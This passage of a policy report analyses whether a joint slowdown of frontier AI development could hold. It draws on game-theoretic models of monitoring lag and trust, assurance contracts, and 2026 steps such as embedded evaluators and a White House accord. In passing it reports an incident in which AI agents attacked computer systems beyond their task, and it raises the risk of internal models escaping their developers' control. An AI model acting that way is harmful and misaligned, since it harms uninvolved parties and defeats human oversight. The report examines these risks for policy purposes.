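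Six cases cannot settle which features matter. Five features, each present or absent, can combine in 32 ways, and the table has seven rows. Both of the most durable limits had visibility and substitutes, so we can't tell from these cases whether either would have been enough alone. The cases also aren't independent, since the same two governments dominated three of the rows and the scientists worried about mirror life consciously took Asilomar as a model. The comparison supports the modest claim that a limit is fragile when rivals can't see a breach and have no other way to get what the limit denies them.

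Maas is cautious about applying this history to AI. In several past cases of unilateral restraint, the technology would have taken years to develop before there was anything to sell, or a single institution controlled the work. AI developers have many competitors and profitable products at every stage. AI Impacts points out that AI development is also harder to detect. A half-built nuclear power station is easy to recognise, while a data centre training a new AI model may look much like one updating a search engine.

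## What would make a joint slowdown of AI hold?

At Davos in January 2026, Hassabis and Amodei said they would favour a pause if every competitor joined. If they meant it, their companies could in principle stop together. Fudenberg and Koh quote the exchange at the start of *Racing to Ruin* and examine two obstacles that would remain. Each company may be slow to learn what its rival is doing, and it may doubt that the rival would ever stop.

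### When news travels slowly

In the baseline version of Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm sees at once when the other stops. They then add a monitoring lag, a delay before a firm learns what its rival has done, which varies at random around a known average. The lag makes stopping first less attractive, because the firm's own technology stands still while its rival gains ground, and the danger continues until the rival notices and stops too.

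In a numerical example with two firms, taking one unit of time as a year, a firm's own progress raises its profits by about 50 per cent a year and its rival's progress lowers them by about 25 per cent. The discount rate is 10 per cent. The hazard rate is 1, which means a 63 per cent chance of disaster within a year of racing. Stopping together is worth 10 years of current profit to each firm, racing forever is worth 1.2 years, and stopping alone while the rival never stops is worth 0.7 years.

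Even when both firms have this much to gain from a joint stop, racing forever is an equilibrium if the average monitoring lag is longer than 15 years. With a shorter lag, every equilibrium ends in a stop. Each firm still wants the other to stop first, because the last to stop finishes slightly ahead, so both go somewhat too far. Once monitoring is fast, halving the lag roughly halves Fudenberg and Koh's upper bound on the average overshoot.

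So if slow news were the only obstacle, quite crude monitoring would be enough to prevent a permanent race in this example.

### When firms doubt each other

Now suppose that each firm thinks its rival may be a fanatic that will never stop. Trust here means the probability that the rival is rational. Rational firms can stop in two ways: both can stop on an agreed date, or one can stop first and wait for the other to notice. Fudenberg and Koh's formulas give the trust that each way requires in the same example:

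| Average monitoring lag | Trust needed to stop together | Trust needed to stop first |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 7.5% | 23.8% |
| 1 year | 12.2% | 11.1% |
| 6 months | 18.5% | 7.9% |

Stopping first is easier when firms learn sooner whether a rival has stopped, because the rival responds sooner. But stopping together is harder. On the agreed date, each firm is tempted to keep racing until it has confirmation that the other has stopped. If confirmation takes three years, a firm that waits for it when its rival has stopped gets only 4.6 instead of 10, because it prolongs the danger. If confirmation takes six months, the firm gets 8.1. Firms lose less by waiting when the lag is shorter, so they need more trust in each other to stop on time.

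Better monitoring can make cooperation harder before it makes it easier. Suppose that two firms in the model each see an 8.3 per cent chance that the other is rational. With a three-year monitoring lag, they could stop together. With a one-year lag, they can't stop together and neither will stop first, so every equilibrium is a race that ends in disaster. With a six-month lag, a firm may be willing to stop first, but two rational firms could still race forever with a probability of up to 90 per cent. Instant monitoring would lower that maximum to 30 per cent.

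The trust levels in the table are low only because the danger is so extreme. With a constant hazard of 15 per cent a year, firms would need 73 per cent trust to stop together and 19 per cent to stop first. These figures assume a one-year lag, a discount rate of 5 per cent and the profit figures from the earlier illustration, in which a firm gains 10 per cent from its own progress and loses 6 per cent from its rival's.

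None of this is a good argument for secrecy, because a fine for stopping late would remove the gain from waiting, and inspectors could be in place before the agreed date. The result also depends on stops being permanent. Fudenberg and Koh expect that if firms could resume development, the threat of a renewed race could support either an earlier stop or a longer race.

State risk is the risk that remains after everyone has stopped. When it is present, a firm compares its gain from continuing with λ′/(r + λ) and stops if the gain is smaller. Here λ is the hazard, λ′ is the rate at which further development raises it, and r is the discount rate. Suppose the gain is 7 per cent, r is 5 per cent and each year of development adds one percentage point to the hazard. At a hazard of 5 per cent the formula gives 10 per cent, so the firm stops. At 15 per cent it gives 5 per cent, so the firm continues.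 At the higher hazard, the firm is more likely to lose everything anyway, so it has less reason to avoid adding risk.

### Three levels of danger

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh let firms slow down, pause and resume while safety work advances at its own speed. Whether firms pace themselves then depends on the effective hazard, the constant hazard that would make racing from the safe threshold exactly as unattractive as the real, possibly rising one. There are two cutoffs, (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, where g is the speed of safety work as a share of racing speed and α and β are, as before, the gain from a firm's own progress and the loss from its rival's. If α is 10 per cent, β is 6 per cent and safety work moves at half of racing speed, the cutoffs are 2 and 5 per cent a year:

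| Effective hazard | What firms at the safe threshold do |
|---|---|
| Below 2% | They race |
| 2% to 5% | They may race or pace, and both prefer pacing |
| Above 5% | They can pace, and racing regardless of the rival is no longer an equilibrium |

Below the lower cutoff, the firms would not want an agreement, because pacing would cut their joint profit growth from 4 to 2 per cent a year and they would rather accept a hazard of less than 2 per cent.

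An agreement matters most in the middle range, where a firm that slows down alone against a rival that always races gets a short period of safety but loses its lead. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the leader's payoff is only 1.5 per cent lower if it slows down until its rival catches up (0.3396) than if it races at once (0.3448). Two firms can therefore stay in a race they both dislike because the first to slow down would do slightly worse. In the high range, even a leader whose rival always races gains by slowing down for a while.

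Faster safety work makes cooperation easier. If safety work moves at three quarters of racing speed, the cutoffs fall to 1 and 2.5 per cent. Greater patience can also help, because patient firms give more weight to dangers that come later in a race.

But firms can wait too long to agree to a pause. Suppose the hazard is 4 per cent at any distance above the threshold and the discount rate is 5 per cent. Once two equally advanced firms have gone about five years' worth of racing past the threshold, safety work would need ten years to catch up. If they go any further, both would rather keep racing than pause, even though both would have welcomed a pause a few years earlier.

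### Models that rivals cannot see

AI companies use new models internally before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a fixed lag between developing a capability and deploying it, during which the rival cannot see it. A firm can use the lag to race in secret, and by the time its rival responds, it has a lasting lead. In the low range, pacing fails whatever the lag, and in the high range it can survive any lag. In the middle range it survives only if the lag is short enough. With the same profit and discount figures, I calculate these limits from their formula:

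| Hazard | Longest lag at which firms can keep pacing |
|---|---|
| 2.1% | 13 months |
| 2.2% | 27 months |
| 2.5% | 5.6 years |

If profits, dangers and discounting all moved ten times as fast, each lag would be a tenth as long, so a 13-month lag would shrink to about six weeks. An AI company could easily keep a model to itself for that long.

In the later model, faster monitoring always helps, unlike in *Racing to Ruin*. Firms know that their rivals are rational, and a firm that has slowed down can speed up again if it discovers cheating, so it has less reason to wait for proof. Close monitoring therefore works well with a slowdown that companies can reverse. However, the model probably understates the danger of secrecy, because it assumes that hidden capabilities cause no harm until the firm deploys them. A company's internal AI systems could escape its control or speed up its research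 long before release.

### When states would choose to pause

Roussel and colleagues give exact conditions for two states. They set the value of winning the race to superintelligence safely at 1 and measure the cost of losing control, C, on the same scale. A state prefers to pause alongside a rival that pauses if

C ≥ (W / (1 − s)) × (1 − e^(−B)) × L − 1

W is the winner's advantage, s is the safety level of a state that races, and L is the chance that the rival wins if both choose the same policy. B is (1 − s) divided by the measure of technological uncertainty. For equally advanced states in a winner-takes-all race, W is 1 and L is 0.5. If racing carries a 15 per cent risk and uncertainty is 0.1, B is 1.5 and the condition becomes C ≥ 1.59. A state would pause even if its rival raced if C were at least 8.86, according to a similar formula. Between those values, the states are in an assurance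 game.

How sure each state must be that the other will pause depends heavily on C, which measures how bad losing control would be compared with how good winning would be. If losing control is twice as bad as winning is good, each state has to be 79 per cent sure. If it is five times as bad, 20 per cent is enough. Persuading governments that the danger is serious may therefore help an agreement hold as much as better inspections would.

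A lead gives the two states different incentives. Suppose C is 2.5 and one state would win 88 per cent of the time if both followed the same policy. The leader would pause whatever its rival did. The state behind would race even if the leader paused, because cutting corners is its only real chance of winning. It would join a pause only if C were at least 3.56.

The moratorium modeled by Roussel and colleagues is milder than the word suggests, because a state that pauses can still win the race, with perfect safety. Their formulas therefore describe a careful race better than a ban. Under a permanent ban, nobody would win, and states would give up more.

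They argue that governments increasingly see the danger, citing opinion polls, expert warnings and the declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023. This is evidence of concern, but a government gives up little by signing a declaration, so signing is weaker evidence of what it would give up for a slowdown.

### How to make "I will if you will" binding

An assurance contract commits each company to stop on a fixed date if enough others have signed by then. Because the commitment depends on signatures, companies don't wait forever for each other to stop first. If too few sign, no company has to stop. Crowdfunding sites use the same rule when they refund the backers of a project that misses its target.

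In the assurance game from the start of this report, each developer gets 2 if both race. If they will race unless both sign, a developer that signs gets 4 if its rival also signs and 2 if it doesn't, while one that refuses gets 2 either way. Signing cannot leave a developer worse off, so it no longer has to be two-thirds sure that its rival will do the same before committing.

The contract can also work in the prisoner's dilemma if racing after both have signed carries a penalty of more than 1. A signer then gets 3 if the rival signs and 2 if it doesn't. Someone other than the signer has to control the penalty, as with the smokers' deposits in the Philippines. If a company could earn $10 billion by racing in secret and inspectors would catch it half the time, the penalty would have to be more than $20 billion to deter it.

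The economist Alexander Tabarrok has proposed improving the contract by having an organiser pay those who signed if it fails. Signing is then better than refusing, even for someone who expects the others to refuse.

Choosing how many signatures to require is harder. If five developers are each 90 per cent likely to sign, independently of one another, there is a 59 per cent chance that all five sign and a 92 per cent chance that at least four do. An agreement that requires only four is therefore more likely to take effect, but it may leave one developer free to race. If all five must sign, each has a veto, the same problem that has kept the 1996 nuclear test ban from entering into force.

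### What developers and governments did in 2026

None of the main steps taken in 2026 was a contract of this kind:

| Step | Who has to comply | What others can check | Cost of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pacing the Frontier* statement, July | Nobody | Nothing | None |
| Amodei's proposals, September and November | Anthropic, for the evaluators it promised to admit | Its safety practices | Damage to its reputation |
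| White House accord, September | Six companies, voluntarily | Safety controls, through audits | Damage to their reputations |
| Embedded evaluators, October and November | Anthropic and OpenAI, on terms they agreed | What the evaluators can see and publish | A critical public report |
| US–China incident hotline | The two governments | Incidents that either side reports | No announced penalty |
| Britain's proposed compact | Nobody yet | Independent checks, if states agree | Not yet settled |

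**The employees' statement.** In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI research. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed partly because the statement helps establish common knowledge, meaning that people know about a need for coordination and also know that others know. Common knowledge is useful in an assurance game. But employees cannot commit their employers, and a company that intended to race would lose nothing by letting its staff sign.

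In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and in an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. He proposed three steps. Each leading company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. The plan committed only Anthropic, and only to the first step. Fudenberg and Koh report that Hassabis, Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, soon voiced support for pacing.

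In his November sequel, Amodei outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI without human help), and pacing of frontier AI development. Such a law could bind unwilling companies, and courts could punish violations. It would also need a measurable limit. In the laboratory games described earlier, groups mostly kept to a limit when they knew what it was and failed when it was vague, so a cap on something inspectors can count, such as computing power, might hold better than a ban on progress that is "too fast".

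**The White House accord.** On 29 September, President Trump published an accord on "super intelligence", his preferred term for AI in general. The signatories were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). The companies promised internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*), though federal legislation could follow (Free Press Journal, 2026, *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*).

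These promises cover how companies supervise their models, not how fast they develop them, so a company could keep every promise in the accord and still race. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice-president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The audits could still become the start of a monitoring system if the companies later agreed on a limit.

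**Embedded evaluators** come closest to what the theory requires. Anthropic announced in October, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had given employee-like access to six staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

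METR now has people inside two rival companies. If those companies agreed to a limit, METR could in principle tell each of them whether the other was keeping to it, long before a secret model reached the public. Fudenberg and Koh suggest using evaluators of this kind to shorten the lag in detecting a breach. For now there is no shared limit to check, and any delay in publication adds to the lag. Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, although those supervisors can call on a regulator with legal powers and METR can only publish what it finds.

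In a footnote to his November essay, Amodei welcomed White House steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could stop one government from mistaking the other's accident for an attack. It would do much less to reveal secret development, because each side decides what to report.

Britain's plan is at an earlier stage. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, published by the UK Prime Minister's Office on 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. The compact could go further than the hotline if states accept the independent checks. Disclosure alone would not prevent them from racing.

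### Competition law and the companies in front

Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to restrict what they sell, because such agreements usually harm their customers. An agreement to delay better AI models could look like a cartel even if its purpose was safety. Amodei accepts that some of the most useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support. A government could exempt a safety agreement from this law or impose the slowdown itself.

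How much competition law hinders a joint slowdown depends on the level of danger. When the danger is in the high range of Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms have reason to slow down even without a deal. In the middle range, they could end up either racing or pacing. The easiest way to settle on pacing would be to talk to each other, but competition lawyers would warn them against that.

A slowdown can help smaller firms if it holds back only the frontier. In the pacing equilibrium, the firm behind keeps racing until it catches up, while the leader eventually waits unless the frontier is already too far past the threshold. Requiring every developer to pay for expensive audits, however, would hurt smaller firms and protect the leading companies from competition, which other critics fear a slowdown would do.

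This reply is a problem for Amodei, who says that coordinated pacing could give developers time for safety work without sacrificing commercial advantage or America's lead. The leaders could keep their advantage if everyone slowed down by the same proportion, which is what the critics object to, but they would lose part of it if only the frontier slowed down. The leaders will probably favour the first kind of rule, so their support for pacing doesn't by itself show that a particular rule is fair.

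### Could China take part?

The most common objection to an American slowdown is that China would continue. Roussel and colleagues quote the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, which argued that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China" and pointed to Alibaba, a Chinese technology company that had announced a plan for superintelligence and more than $53 billion of investment. This argument is a reason for the United States not to stop alone, but it doesn't show that China would refuse a joint slowdown, in which Chinese companies would no longer have to match American spending.

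Verification is the harder part of the objection. Inspectors can find large data centres more easily than they can tell what the computers inside are doing, and neither government has METR's kind of access to the other's laboratories. But a state that fears losing control more can accept weaker evidence that its rival has paused. Suppose a state starts out 50 per cent sure that its rival has paused. In Roussel and colleagues' example with C at 2, it would need evidence almost four times as likely to appear if the rival had paused as if it had not. With C at 5, it would be confident enough without any inspection.

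Amodei wants to seek coordination with China while keeping American export controls on AI technology. These aims conflict in Roussel and colleagues' model, where a larger American lead makes the United States more willing to pause but makes China less willing, because cutting corners becomes China's best hope of winning. The controls could still help if they made cheating slower and easier to detect, or if the United States could offer to relax them in return for inspections. A policy of never relaxing them would rule out that offer.

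### The cost of waiting, and of never restarting

A slowdown would also delay any benefits of AI. Amodei, who thinks AI could help cure most major diseases within five to ten years, writes that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, a year's delay would lead to about six million more deaths. But if the delay made a disaster that would kill all eight billion people one percentage point less likely, it would save 80 million lives on average. On these assumptions, the delay would save more lives than it lost if it made the disaster more than 0.075 percentage points less likely.

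That comparison depends on how developers use the year. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because researchers couldn't have learned much about controlling stronger models from the weak ones they had then. He now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Critics can fairly reply that researchers may say the same at each new level of capability, so anyone who proposes a delay should say what work it is for.

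A pause might also never end. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely. Scientists may never reach that consensus, and nobody would be responsible for declaring that they had. For comparison, the American ban on strep A vaccine trials lasted about three decades.

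Pacing reduces this danger because development never stops completely. A pause could instead have a fixed end date, with a vote needed to extend it. But if developers know the date, they can spend the pause buying chips and preparing designs, and race faster when it ends. An agreement could allow development to restart in small steps, each after an agreed safety test, so developers would gain less from being ready on the first day.
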